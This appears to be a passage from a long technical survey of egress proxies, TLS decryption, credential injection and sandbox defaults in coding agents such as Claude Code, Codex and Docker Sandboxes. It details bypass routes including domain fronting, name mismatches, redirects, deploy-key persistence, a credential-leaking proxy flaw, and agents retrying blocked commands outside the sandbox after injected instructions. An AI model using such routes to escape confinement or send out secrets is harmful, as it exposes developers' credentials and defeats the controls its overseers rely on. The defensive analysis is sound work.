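| Another port on the host | Out of reach, because loopback is separate | Refused | Rejected if the rule covers loopback |
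| UDP | No route | Refused | Rejected if the rule covers all protocols |
| DNS lookup | No DNS server within reach | Refused if the profile also blocks mDNSResponder | Rejected if the rule also blocks the local lookup service |
| Unix socket | Open if the socket's file is visible, unless seccomp blocks it | Refused unless the profile allows it | Open |
| Child process | Inherits the namespace | Inherits the profile | Normally keeps the same account |

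A program can also use a CONNECT or SOCKS request to ask the proxy to connect to a raw IP address. The kernel allows this because the program is connecting only to the proxy, so the proxy's rules must cover IP addresses as well as domain names.

Blocking UDP disrupts some ordinary work. In Claude Code's sandbox, ping fails, and so does HTTP/3, the newest version of the web protocol, which runs over UDP. Codex accepts UDP over SOCKS by default when its proxy is on.

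DNS has also caused trouble for Codex on macOS. The sandbox profile allowed connections only to the proxy, so it blocked tools that ignore the proxy variables and send their own DNS queries. *codex-network-proxy* (2026) records a change that lets commands contact outside servers on port 53, the DNS port, but only when the setting `allow_local_binding` is on. OpenAI describes that setting as widening access to local and private addresses, so a developer who turns it on to reach a local server may not expect that data could then leak through DNS.

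Unix sockets are the main weakness of the Linux design, because the network namespace doesn't control sockets that programs find by path. A command may be able to use a privileged host service's network access if that service's socket is visible in the sandbox. The sandbox can hide the socket's file or block Unix sockets with seccomp. The relay needs a Unix socket itself, so it has to start before the seccomp filter applies to the command.

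### Codex's two network modes

Codex commands have no network access by default. In November 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described a Linux version of the sandbox that used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network system calls. OpenAI now lists bubblewrap and seccomp as the Linux default.

The source change that added Codex's relay, *feat(linux-sandbox)*, also gave the seccomp filter two network modes. `Restricted` keeps the older behaviour of blocking the network. `ProxyRouted` lets a command open internet sockets, which it needs to reach the relay, but blocks new Unix sockets. Internet sockets are safe inside the empty namespace because they can reach only the relay. On the host's network they could connect directly to the internet, which is a good reason for Codex to allow the relay only with bubblewrap.

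Users meet these modes through two separate settings. One turns network access on, and the other sends that access through the proxy:

| Network access | Proxy | What commands can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | Nothing outside |
| On | Off | Any server, directly |
| On | On | Only what the proxy's policy allows |

The proxy is off by default, so a developer who turns on network access to install a package but doesn't turn on the proxy gives the set-up script an open connection. Organisations can require the proxy. An earlier change, *feat(sandbox): enforce proxy-aware network routing in sandbox*, made Codex request proxy-only networking on Linux when such managed requirements were active.

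When Codex's proxy is on, an empty list of allowed domains blocks every outside server. Until version 0.0.16, sandbox-runtime, the Anthropic package on which Claude Code builds its sandbox, mishandled an empty list. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that if a policy allowed no domains, the package did not properly enforce the network sandbox, and sandboxed code could make requests outside it. The settings would have looked as strict as possible, so a user could have found the fault only by trying a direct connection from inside the sandbox.

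## What the proxy can see: hostnames and encrypted traffic

The proxy blocked the set-up script's post to `collector.example` because it could read that hostname in the CONNECT request. If the script instead posted the secret to `api.github.com`, which many developers allow so that their agents can open pull requests, the hostname would pass the check. TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, would hide from the proxy most of what distinguishes this theft from ordinary work.

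### What stays readable

curl names the host and port in its CONNECT request. Once the tunnel is open, it starts a TLS handshake with a message called the ClientHello, which normally includes the server's name in plain text. A server that hosts several sites needs this name to choose the right certificate. After the handshake, TLS encrypts the method (such as GET or POST), the path, the headers with any tokens in them, and the body. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes a system that runs each agent job in its own small virtual machine. On HTTPS connections that its proxy does not decrypt, the proxy sees only the host, port and server name.

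A proxy that can't inspect encrypted traffic can't allow downloads from a host while blocking uploads to it. An early version of Codex's proxy, from January 2026, had a limited mode that allowed only HTTP methods meant for reading. That mode had to block all CONNECT and SOCKS tunnels because the proxy couldn't inspect which methods the client used inside them.

A firewall can also read the server name without acting as an HTTP proxy. Vercel, a hosting company, built such a firewall for its sandboxes so that it could apply different rules to websites that share an IP address. The firewall also works with encrypted database connections, which an HTTP proxy would break.

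### How an allowlist matches a name

The proxy compares the requested hostname with its list of allowed hosts, but products interpret the entries differently. In Claude Code, an entry without a port allows every port on that host. In Tracekit Box, such an entry allows only the standard web ports, 80 and 443, and an entry with a port allows only that port. ZTAC's entries always pair a host with a port, so allowing a public website doesn't also expose an administration service on another port of the same machine.

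Most lists also accept wildcards. In Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, `*.example.com` matches `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself, so a user who lists only the wildcard will see requests to `example.com` fail. An overly broad wildcard does more harm, because many hosting services give each customer a subdomain. For example, `*.on.aws` would cover functions that any Amazon cloud customer can publish there.

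Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a setting from April 2026, `deniedDomains`, that blocks a domain even when a wildcard would allow it. Claude Code's domain rules for its web-fetching tool also apply to sandboxed commands, but there a wildcard works only at the start of a domain name or on its own. A rule denying `example.*` would therefore block matching domains for the fetching tool but not for a sandboxed script.

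A server can also redirect a request away from the host that the proxy checked, by telling the client to repeat it at another address. If curl follows a redirect to a new host, it has to ask the proxy for a new tunnel, and the proxy checks the new name. A program that fetches pages for the agent needs to make this check itself. ZTAC's broker, which makes all network requests for the agent, checks every redirect and follows it only to an address that the agent could have reached without approval. When Commey removed the broker's strict network rules, attacks succeeded through a redirect to an internal service and through another port on an allowed host.

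### When the client gives a false name

The client writes a hostname in the CONNECT request, in the handshake, and in the Host header inside the encrypted request. The Host header tells a web server which site the client wants. The protocols don't require these three names to match.

A false name in the CONNECT request does little by itself, because the proxy looks up that name and connects to the allowed host's real server. But that server may belong to a content delivery network (CDN), which serves many customers' sites from the same addresses. In domain fronting, the client puts an allowed domain in the TLS handshake and a different domain in the encrypted Host header. The proxy sees only the allowed domain, while the CDN reads the Host header and passes the request to the other site. If an attacker runs that site, they receive any secret in the request.

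A client can also name an allowed host in the CONNECT request and a different one in the TLS handshake. A proxy that checks only the CONNECT request would miss the difference. Ghosh's proxy refuses connections where the two names differ, and it also refuses handshakes that encrypt the server name. *Domain Decoupling Attack* (2026) measured how often servers accept a similar mismatch. Of 1,069,048 domains, 95.8% accepted a TLS connection that named an outside domain, and 84.6% returned the content of the site named in the connection. The study concerned filters on DNS lookups rather than agent proxies, but these filters and proxies that check only the CONNECT request both approve one name and then let the client ask the server for another.

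Ghosh's comparison can't detect a false Host header on a connection that the proxy does not decrypt. Whether domain fronting works there depends on the hosting service:

- **Microsoft:** Azure Front Door, its CDN, rejects mismatched names unless both domains belong to the same customer subscription, according to Microsoft's *General availability* (2023). Azure Functions, which runs customers' code on request, also rejects them.
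- **Amazon:** Feisty Duck, which publishes a newsletter on TLS, reported years ago that Amazon had acted against fronting. But Lantern, a project that builds tools against internet censorship, summarises research in which fronting still worked on AWS Lambda in early 2026. Lambda is Amazon's equivalent of Azure Functions.
- **Google, Fastly, Vercel and Netlify/CloudFront:** Lantern also summarises the documentation of an open-source fronting tool, which lists all four as routing by the Host header in May 2026. Google had publicly withdrawn support for fronting by then.

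The Lambda result matters most for stolen secrets, because a request that names one customer's function can reach another customer's, and an attacker can publish a function. The tool's documentation is weaker evidence because it covers a set of well-known destinations, while a thief needs a destination they control.

### Decrypting at the proxy

TLS termination means that the proxy decrypts the traffic and opens its own encrypted connection to the destination. microsandbox, which runs untrusted code in small virtual machines, offers it as an option. So does Codex's proxy, according to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026). It relies on a certificate authority (CA), whose signature tells a program that a server's certificate is genuine. For the script's post to GitHub, it works as follows:

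1. Before the command starts, the launcher adds the proxy's own CA to the list of authorities that programs in the sandbox trust. The CA's private key stays outside.
2. curl sends its CONNECT request for `api.github.com`, and the proxy accepts.
3. When curl starts the handshake, the proxy answers in GitHub's place. It presents a certificate for `api.github.com` that it has signed with its own CA.
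4. curl trusts that CA, so it encrypts the request for the proxy, which decrypts it and reads the method, path, headers and body.
5. The proxy applies its rules. If they forbid the request, it returns an error and GitHub receives nothing.
6. If they allow the request, the proxy opens a second TLS connection to the real `api.github.com`, checks GitHub's certificate, and forwards the request.

The CA's private key needs protection, because anyone who holds it can impersonate any website to programs that trust the CA. By default microsandbox keeps one CA on the host and reuses it for every sandbox. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a service that creates a separate, short-lived CA for each sandbox, so a leaked key would be useful in only one sandbox and for a limited time.

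Once the proxy has decrypted a request, it can apply rules to parts of a website. deer, a small open-source sandbox for Claude Code, allows only paths under `/repos/` and `/graphql` on GitHub's API. This is still broad, because `/repos/` covers every repository on GitHub, including an attacker's. A stricter rule could allow uploads only to paths under the developer's own account, or refuse requests that carry another account's token. Path rules can't do much with `/graphql`, because many kinds of operation use that same path and differ only in the request body.

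*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a more detailed policy for the sandboxes that run its tasks. The policy is an ordered list of rules on host, path and method, followed by ready-made rules for common package registries. The proxy refuses any request that matches none of these rules. It checks each request inside the tunnel, because one connection can carry many requests. A sandbox can use one policy during set-up and switch to another before the agent's first command.

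In some *Avalon-M1* tasks, the agent has to fix bugs in existing Go projects. Go's public download server has later versions of those projects, which could contain the fix, and copies under other owners' names. A hostname rule could only allow or block the whole server, so the proxy also checks paths. It refuses the paths of each task's project and its copies before it applies the general rule that allows the server.

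Someone has to write such rules for each project. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) instead uses a language model for many of these decisions, to check whether a system call or network request is safe and necessary for the task. In the paper's tests of 340 attacks, the success rate fell from 99.41% for an unsupervised agent to 10.59% with these checks. The attacks included file deletion and other local damage, so the result doesn't measure network filtering alone. The remaining success rate is also high when an attacker can try repeatedly.

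### Claude Code's built-in proxy

In June 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Code's built-in proxy did not decrypt or inspect TLS traffic. By October the proxy still left traffic encrypted by default, but Anthropic had added an experimental setting, `network.tlsTerminate`, which decrypts requests so that the proxy can insert real credentials. The setting doesn't filter content, so it would not stop the script's post to GitHub.

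Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may use domain fronting or similar techniques to reach hosts outside the allowlist. It advises users who need a stronger guarantee to run their own decrypting proxy and install its CA certificate in the sandbox. That proxy then has to do its own filtering, including any check for local addresses.

### What decryption costs

Some programs reject the proxy's certificate. Those that use their own list of trusted authorities instead of the system's need separate configuration. Others accept only one particular certificate for their server, and usually need an exception that leaves their traffic encrypted.

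On macOS, tools written in Go, such as `gh` and `terraform`, may fail certificate checks under Seatbelt even without a decrypting proxy. Anthropic suggests running them outside the sandbox. For users whose own proxy decrypts traffic, it suggests turning on `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation` instead, which also weakens the sandbox's protection.

The proxy can also read every secret in the traffic it decrypts. Freestyle, another sandbox provider, lists credentials, cookies and request bodies among them. An attacker who breaks into the proxy could collect these secrets from every command that uses it, and poorly configured logging could save them.

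A decrypting proxy also requires trusting more code. A proxy that only forwards tunnels has to parse the CONNECT request and then copy bytes, while one that decrypts has to parse whole web requests from hostile code, issue certificates, and check the real server's certificate, which the client can no longer do. Ghosh ran automated tests with malformed input on 15 parts of Tracekit Box, including its address parsing and handshake checks, and found nine faults, all since fixed. Some of those parts were unrelated to the network, so the count doesn't measure the risk of decryption.

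*Connection Escrow* (2026) proposes a way to read requests on Linux without terminating TLS. It attaches a probe to the function that a program calls to encrypt data, and copies up to 16 KiB from each call before encryption. The program still checks the real server's certificate, and the sandbox needs no extra CA. However, the probe has to recognise each program's encryption code, and Go programs, which carry their own copy of that code, need a separate version of the probe. If the probe captures no readable data in time, the system blocks the request, so a harmless tool with unfamiliar encryption code loses its network access.

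### Asking about each domain or fixing the list

An allowlist written in advance will miss hosts that a task turns out to need. The proxy can refuse these or hold the connection while someone decides. Tracekit Box waits up to two minutes for a person on the host, and limits how many requests can be pending so that an agent can't flood that person with them. Products differ in how much one approval covers:

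| Approval | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, "Yes" | The host, for the rest of the session |
| Claude Code, "Yes, and don't ask again" | The host, in later sessions too |
| Claude Code, auto mode | The hosts listed for one command, while it runs |
| ZTAC | One exact request, once, within ten minutes |

In January 2026 guidance, NVIDIA recommends a new approval for every action that would otherwise break the sandbox's limits, such as a network connection, and writes that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." By that standard, both of Claude Code's "Yes" options are too broad. A user might approve a file-sharing site so that a build can download a library, and a script could then upload the `.env` file there without another prompt.

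NVIDIA also wants to keep prompts rare, since users stop reading them. It suggests a narrow allowlist for routine hosts, an organisation-wide denylist that users can't override, and a prompt for any other host. When the prompt names only a host, even a careful user has little basis for a decision, because downloading a library and uploading a secret can produce the same prompt.

Claude Code's auto mode has a separate model review the requested hosts together with the command, and opens those hosts only for that command. This limits later misuse, but while a setup script runs, it can still send a secret to a host it needs for installation.

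With a fixed list, such as the one Claude Code's `strictAllowlist` setting enforces, the proxy refuses every unlisted host instead of prompting, which suits agents that run unattended. If an agent needs an unlisted host, its work stops until someone edits the list. Each entry also approves that host for every later command, so an organisation that relies on a fixed list has more reason to keep it short and, where its proxy decrypts traffic, to restrict methods and paths as well.

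## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox and adding them at the proxy

A sandbox can hide key files and strip keys from the environment, but many commands need a key to work. `gh` can't open a pull request without a GitHub token, so Apache Magpie's configuration runs it outside the sandbox. Credential injection lets such commands run inside the sandbox while the real key stays outside. The egress proxy adds the key to a request after checking the request's destination.

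Keeping keys outside the sandbox matters because a copied key is hard to revoke before someone uses it. Two researchers at Stony Brook University planted Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic keys in 300 software images on public registries, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). In the first round, of 100 images, bots used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes. Bots scan those registries constantly, so a key sent privately to one thief might go unused for longer, but a developer may still have very little time to notice the leak and revoke the key.

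### What the sandbox holds instead

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines and uses a proxy on the host to intercept their outgoing requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the proxy decides whether a request matches a service the agent uses, which header to write, and what value to give it. The proxy then overwrites the header that carries the key and forwards the request. The agent sees only a placeholder for the key, which is useless if stolen.

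The placeholder is there because many programs won't start if the variable for their key is empty. Some also check that the value looks like a real key, and Docker offers a separate kind of secret for those programs.

The proxy has to decrypt HTTPS requests before it can add the key. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes the same requirement for a similar feature in another product. If the proxy leaves a program's traffic encrypted, the server receives the placeholder instead of the key and rejects it.

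Injection also fails if the real key enters the sandbox by another route. Docker introduced SSH access to its sandboxes in July 2026. Five days later it released a fix because SSH sessions were copying variables such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and `GH_TOKEN` from the developer's machine into the sandbox. Docker's release notes (2026) list a similar fix in August for login tokens from Claude's desktop app.

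### A git push from Claude Code on the web

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a sandbox in the cloud. Anthropic designed it so that git credentials and signing keys never enter that sandbox. A push to GitHub works as follows:

1. git connects to Anthropic's git proxy and presents a scoped credential made for that proxy.
2. The proxy verifies the credential.
3. It checks what the push would change, including the repository and the branch.
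4. If the push is within the session's limits, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and sends the push on.

The proxy can check which branches a push would update because git lists them before it sends the commits. GitHub lets users restrict a token to chosen repositories but not to one branch, so this check gives the sandbox less access than the token allows. If the set-up script steals the sandbox's scoped credential, the thief can't use it to log in to GitHub.

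Compromised code in the sandbox can still push a security hole to the permitted branch, and the developer might merge it. It can also commit a secret from the workspace, which anyone could then read if the repository is public. Anthropic therefore goes too far when it writes that, even if code in the sandbox is compromised, "the user is kept safe from further harm".

### An API call through Aegis OS

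A token for GitHub's API can do much more than push commits, so the proxy needs more detailed rules. In Aegis OS, each secret has its own list of permitted domains, methods and path prefixes. Zhao gives the example of a GitHub token that works only for GET and POST requests under `/repos/acme/`, and for GET requests to `/user`. Suppose the agent runs a command that files an issue in one of acme's repositories:

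1. The command puts the placeholder `$AOS_SECRET_GH` in the header where GitHub expects a token.
2. The request reaches this agent's own proxy listener, so a program can't pose as another agent by forging a header.
3. The proxy converts the path to a standard form and compares the domain, method and path with the secret's rules. Without the conversion, a path could begin with the approved prefix and then step back out of it.
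4. The proxy scans the URL's query and the body for placeholders, stored secrets, and text in the format of common keys.
5. If the request passes, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards it. Otherwise it returns a 403.

The scan looks for placeholders because the proxy must not fill them in everywhere. If the proxy also replaced placeholders in request bodies, a script could write one into a public issue and the proxy would publish the real token. Replies can also leak tokens. For example, httpbin.org, a site for testing web requests, returns the headers it receives, so if the proxy added the token to a request to that site, the reply would carry the token into the sandbox.

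Zhao ran 80 attacks on Aegis OS, ten in each of eight categories, and reports that none succeeded on macOS or Linux. Only one category tests the rules for injected secrets:

| Attempts | What the attack tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Send the GitHub token to a different domain that the proxy allows | Refused |
| 4 | Use the token on GitHub's API with a forbidden path or method | Refused |
| 2 | Put another secret in the query or body of a request to an approved path | Refused |

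When Zhao switched off these rules and the scan, all ten attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that the other components don't stop these attacks, but Zhao wrote each category of attack to test one component and says the result is partly by design. The 100% success rate against an unprotected machine is also by design. Zhao's model of a sandbox without a proxy, with the network on and the real token in its environment, also stopped none of the ten. Claude Code's sandbox has a proxy, so this result doesn't show how much Aegis OS adds to an existing product.

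The evaluation also assumes that every command goes through Aegis OS. Coding agents have their own tools for running commands, which the user has to disable or have the agent redirect. The user also has to set up a temporary certificate authority so the proxy can decrypt HTTPS requests from ordinary command-line programs.

The scan covers at most 64 KiB of a body and detects secrets by their value or format. Zhao acknowledges that an agent allowed to write to an approved path could still send out source code, or a secret encoded in a form the scan doesn't detect.

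### Using a key without holding it

When the key is kept outside the sandbox, the set-up script can't copy it but can still send requests that the proxy will authenticate. The damage then depends on what those requests are allowed to do.

| Key outside the sandbox | What a hostile script could still do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub token behind Claude Code's git proxy | Push unwanted commits | The check on repository and branch |
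| GitHub API token in Aegis OS | Read private code and create issues | The rules on domain, method and path |
| SSH key in a helper program on the host | Log in to a server as the developer | A network rule that names the server and port |
| Key for a paid AI model | Run up charges | A spending limit set with the provider |

Docker Sandboxes makes the host's SSH agent available inside the sandbox so that `git push` works. An SSH agent is a program that holds a user's private keys and signs login requests with them. In August 2026 Docker described what an attack on Cursor would do there, as reported in @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*. The malicious code would run but find no `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, because the home directory is outside the sandbox. It could still use the SSH agent to log in.

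An attacker who can use a credential only through the proxy normally loses access when the sandbox stops, whereas a copied key works until someone revokes it. Broad proxy rules can let the attacker keep access after the sandbox stops. Zhao's example rules allow POST requests under `/repos/acme/`, and GitHub's API uses a POST request under a repository's path to add a deploy key, which gives its holder lasting access to the repository. If the token had permission to add deploy keys, a script could register the attacker's key. Allowing only the exact paths the agent needs would prevent this.

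A key's scope also includes which sandboxes can use it. According to Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools*, a secret for a service in Docker Sandboxes is global by default, so every sandbox the developer creates afterwards can use it. If the developer stores a GitHub token for a private project and later opens an unfamiliar repository in a new sandbox, code from that repository can use the same token. Docker also lets users tie a secret to one sandbox, which is safer for any key with write access.

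### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A proxy that adds keys to requests can send those keys to the wrong server. In late 2026 Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that Docker's proxy could do this. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected Docker Sandboxes from version 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0, released on 30 November.

Docker Sandboxes can set up an agent from a package called a kit (Help Net Security, *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails*, 2026). The kit specifies which requests need a key and which header carries it, while the user stores the key on the host (Docker, *Credentials*). People outside Docker also publish kits, so a stranger's kit can help determine where a developer's key goes. The user therefore has to approve a kit's use of a stored key separately, and Docker records the approved domains.

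The proxy didn't enforce that record, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report based on BleepingComputer's coverage. Suppose a developer approves a kit that sends an Anthropic key to Anthropic's servers. The kit's publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, later releases an update that names the attacker's server instead. On the next run, the proxy would check only that the developer had approved the kit's use of Anthropic. It would then add the real key to the request and send it to the new address without requesting new approval.

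The attack didn't require an escape from the virtual machine, and the sandbox never held the key. The policy log recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it, so the entry would have looked ordinary to an administrator.

Thirteen built-in service integrations, including those for Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google, shared the faulty code. PCQuest, a technology magazine, reports that the demonstration used a test Anthropic key and that the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. An attacker also needed control of a kit that the developer had already approved. Docker has supported signed kits since August, but a signature wouldn't show that an update from the kit's publisher was malicious.

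The flaw broke a basic rule of credential injection, that each approval must tie a key to a destination. Whenever the proxy adds a key, it must check that the request is actually going to the destination the user approved, and a kit that names a new destination needs a new approval. Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations, which are separate for API keys and OAuth logins. It treats an approval with no destination as missing, so it fails closed.

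Docker had fixed a similar gap four weeks earlier. Custom secrets with no destination host stopped working in version 0.51.0, according to Docker's release notes (2026). Aegis OS stores the permitted domains with each secret, and four of Zhao's attacks tested whether the proxy enforces them. But those attacks changed only the request, so they wouldn't reveal a flaw that appears when a trusted package changes its own settings after approval.

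Anyone who used third-party kits with an affected version should consider replacing the keys, since the log can't show that they stayed safe. PCQuest also advises checking API usage, bills and repository activity for signs of misuse.

Limits set with the provider still apply when a proxy sends a key to the wrong server. In the Stony Brook study, bots emptied the accounts behind OpenAI and Anthropic keys. But the second round included some keys with restricted permissions, and Help Net Security reports that no bot used those to consume tokens. A coding agent's own model key can't have that restriction, because the agent has to consume tokens to work, so a low spending limit is more practical.

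## What the shipped coding agents confine, and what runs outside

Docker Sandboxes and Aegis OS are separate tools that a developer has to install. A developer who installs neither depends on the coding agent's built-in confinement, which may be off by default. In Claude Code, that confinement covers only part of what the agent does.

### Mechanisms and defaults

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026. Three of them, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, have a sandbox that uses operating system features. Another three leave isolation to containers or similar environments that the user chooses, and the remaining five have no built-in sandbox. The developers of Pi, one of those five, left it out deliberately. They argue in their documentation that a partial sandbox inside the agent "would be easy to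 misunderstand as a security boundary."

The study doesn't cover Cursor or GitHub Copilot, but *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes both among 40 harnesses, using code and documentation dated up to 31 August 2026. Three language models and two researchers independently rated each harness on ten security mechanisms. A rating stood if at least three of the five agreed, and researchers settled the rest. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* rates network isolation and path restriction separately, so it has no single rating for whether a product's sandbox is on.

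| Product | Sandbox mechanism | On by default? | Reads | Writes | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap on Linux and on WSL2, the Linux environment in Windows; none on native Windows | No. The limits in this row apply once the user turns it on | Almost the whole computer | Working directory | No host until the user approves it |
| Codex | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap on Linux, with Landlock as an older fallback; restricted tokens on Windows | Yes | Broadly allowed | Workspace, except `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | Off |
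| Cursor | Unclear | Network isolation yes; path limits unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Restricted |
| Gemini CLI | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap or a choice of container systems on Linux; restricted tokens on Windows | Network isolation no; path limits yes | Depends on the approval mode | Depends on the approval mode | Open until the user turns isolation on |
| GitHub Copilot | Unclear | Network isolation no; path limits yes | Unclear | Unclear | Open until the user turns isolation on |

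Anthropic's documentation supports the entries for Claude Code, and OpenAI's supports the entry that Codex has no network access by default. The defaults for the other three products are the raters' reading of the available material and are less certain. Four of the five raters found too little evidence to decide on Cursor's path limits. The raters disagreed even about Claude Code's network isolation. Three rated it as off until the user turns it on, one as on by default but possible to turn off, and one as always on.

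Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 mechanisms across the 40 harnesses, and 109 of them are off until the user enables them. Both counts include automatic approval of commands, which weakens security and is safer off. Excluding it, users have to enable 83 of the remaining 175.

The default matters because network isolation worked well in tests. Zhu and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot and two other agents coding tasks that contained planted attacks, and checked whether each attack took effect. In the network tasks, installing a package or running a test report could automatically send marked data to an outside server. With isolation off, attacks succeeded in all 40 checks against Codex, all 40 against Claude Code, 20 of 40 against Copilot and 10 of 40 against Gemini CLI. With isolation on, no attack succeeded against any of these four agents.

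Path limits gave much less consistent results. In these tasks, planted documents told the agent to run helper scripts that wrote or deleted files outside the permitted paths. Attacks on Codex succeeded in all 40 checks when it ran without restrictions, and in none when it ran in `workspace-write` mode, which uses the kernel sandbox. Attacks on Claude Code succeeded in 39 of 40 checks, whether the path restriction was on or off. Gemini CLI and Copilot have path limits that users can't turn off, but attacks still succeeded in 38 and 36 of 40 checks, respectively.

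Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot may apply their path limits only to the harness's own file tools, not to programs that a command starts, which would explain their results. "Path limits on" therefore doesn't mean that the kernel would stop the set-up script. All the agents in these tests used GLM-5.2, so the success rates could differ with the vendors' own models.

The products also handle secrets in environment variables differently. Barbaste and colleagues found that Gemini CLI removes variables before each command if their names contain words such as `TOKEN` or `SECRET`, or if their values look like GitHub tokens. In Claude Code, commands inherit the harness's variables unless the user turns on the setting that removes some of them.

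### What Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't cover

A developer can turn on Claude Code's sandbox for one project with `/sandbox`, or for all projects with the `sandbox.enabled` setting. According to Anthropic, the sandbox covers commands Claude runs through the Bash, PowerShell and Monitor tools. The built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it.

Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow its permission rules instead of running in the sandbox. If the model follows an injected instruction to inspect `~/.aws/credentials` and the sandbox denies that path, a shell command can't open the file, but the built-in read tool still can if the permission rules or the user allow it. The key then enters the prompt, and the model can include it in a later command.

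A `Read` deny rule in the permission settings protects credential directories better than a `denyRead` entry in the sandbox settings, which only stops commands from reading them. The `Read` rule stops the file tool, and it also stops commands because Anthropic merges the paths from both sets of rules into the sandbox's configuration.

MCP servers on the developer's machine run outside the sandbox with the developer's access to files and the network, so a malicious or faulty server could read the credentials file. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, such as before a tool call. They are useful for checks and formatting, but a hostile hook would also run outside the sandbox.

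Claude can also control applications on the user's real desktop, outside the sandbox, with a permission prompt for each application. Subagents, the helper agents Claude starts for part of a task, run their shell commands under the parent session's sandbox settings.

### How commands end up outside the sandbox

By default, if bubblewrap or socat is missing on Linux, or the sandbox doesn't support the platform, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Nobody may see that warning during an unattended run. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code refuse to start instead. The sandbox doesn't support native Windows, so an organisation that requires this setting needs an alternative for those machines, such as WSL2 or a container.

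A command that fails inside the sandbox can also be retried outside it. Anthropic lets the model examine the failure and retry the command with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. The retry goes through the normal permission rules, so the user must approve any command the rules don't already allow.

This could undo the protection against the set-up script. When the kernel blocks access to the credentials file, the script may stop with an error, and the model may respond as if the sandbox had blocked a normal installation. The developer then sees a request to rerun an ordinary-looking script. If the developer approves, the script runs outside the sandbox and can read the credentials file.

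Reviewing requests stops some attacks. In another set of tasks by Zhu and colleagues, attacks succeeded in all 60 checks when Claude Code approved everything automatically, and in 26 of 60 when a separate language model reviewed permission requests. The study didn't use human reviewers, so it doesn't show how well a developer would judge a retry. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` removes that decision, because Claude Code then ignores the parameter.

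Codex has a similar setting, the `on-request` approval policy, which lets the agent ask for wider access. The `never` policy rules out both prompts and escalation. Barbaste and colleagues also describe Guardian, a separate model session in Codex that reviews the exact action when a command needs approval. If Guardian times out or returns a malformed answer, Codex blocks the action.

Some tools don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so users can list them under `excludedCommands` to always run them outside it. Anthropic suggests this for `docker`, for Windows programs started from WSL2, and for the Go tools that fail certificate checks on macOS. Excluding `docker` is especially risky because Docker has access to the host. If a tool only needs to write to one more directory, users can allow that with `allowWrite` and keep the tool in the sandbox.

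An organisation can't fully lock `excludedCommands`, Claude Code's list of commands to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code uses the organisation's value for on-or-off settings, but it adds developers' own entries to this list, as it does with lists of paths. Administrators can make it ignore developers' additions to the allowed domains and readable paths, but not to `excludedCommands`. A developer can therefore exclude a command from the sandbox even when the organisation forbids retries outside it.

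| Gap in Claude Code's defaults | What closes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox is off | `sandbox.enabled: true` | File tools, MCP servers and hooks stay outside |
| Commands can read credential files | `Read` deny rules, or `denyRead` for commands only | Secrets at paths nobody listed |
| Commands run if the sandbox can't start | `failIfUnavailable: true` | Commands that the user has excluded |
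| Failed commands can run again outside | `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` | Commands that the user has excluded |
| Developers can exclude more commands | No setting; keep the organisation's list short | Developers' own additions |
| Commands inherit environment variables | `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` | Tokens for services other than Anthropic and cloud providers |
| File tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside | A sandbox, container or virtual machine around the whole agent | Anything the outer boundary permits |

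### Putting the whole agent inside

Anthropic's sandbox-runtime package can start the entire Claude Code process inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Claude Code's file tools, and the hooks and MCP servers it starts, then have the same operating-system limits as shell commands, so an injected instruction can't get around a blocked path by switching from a shell command to the file-reading tool. Anthropic still describes the package as a beta research preview.

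The runtime starts with no network access and very few writable directories. The user has to allow writes to the project, a temporary directory, and the places where Claude Code keeps its settings. The user also has to allow connections to the model provider's servers and, for people who log in with an account, Anthropic's login servers.

These permissions apply to the whole process, so a command can use access that only the harness needs. For example, the set-up script could contact `api.anthropic.com`, because the harness reaches the model there. It could also write to some of Claude Code's settings and leave a hook that runs without a sandbox at the next launch, unless the user blocks those paths with `denyWrite`. Anthropic also tells users to install the runtime outside every writable path.

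The runtime handles configuration errors more safely than the command sandbox handles missing dependencies. It refuses to start if its settings file is empty, unreadable or invalid, but if the default file doesn't exist, it starts with its built-in limits and no network access. Anthropic warns that a successful start therefore doesn't prove the user's settings loaded.

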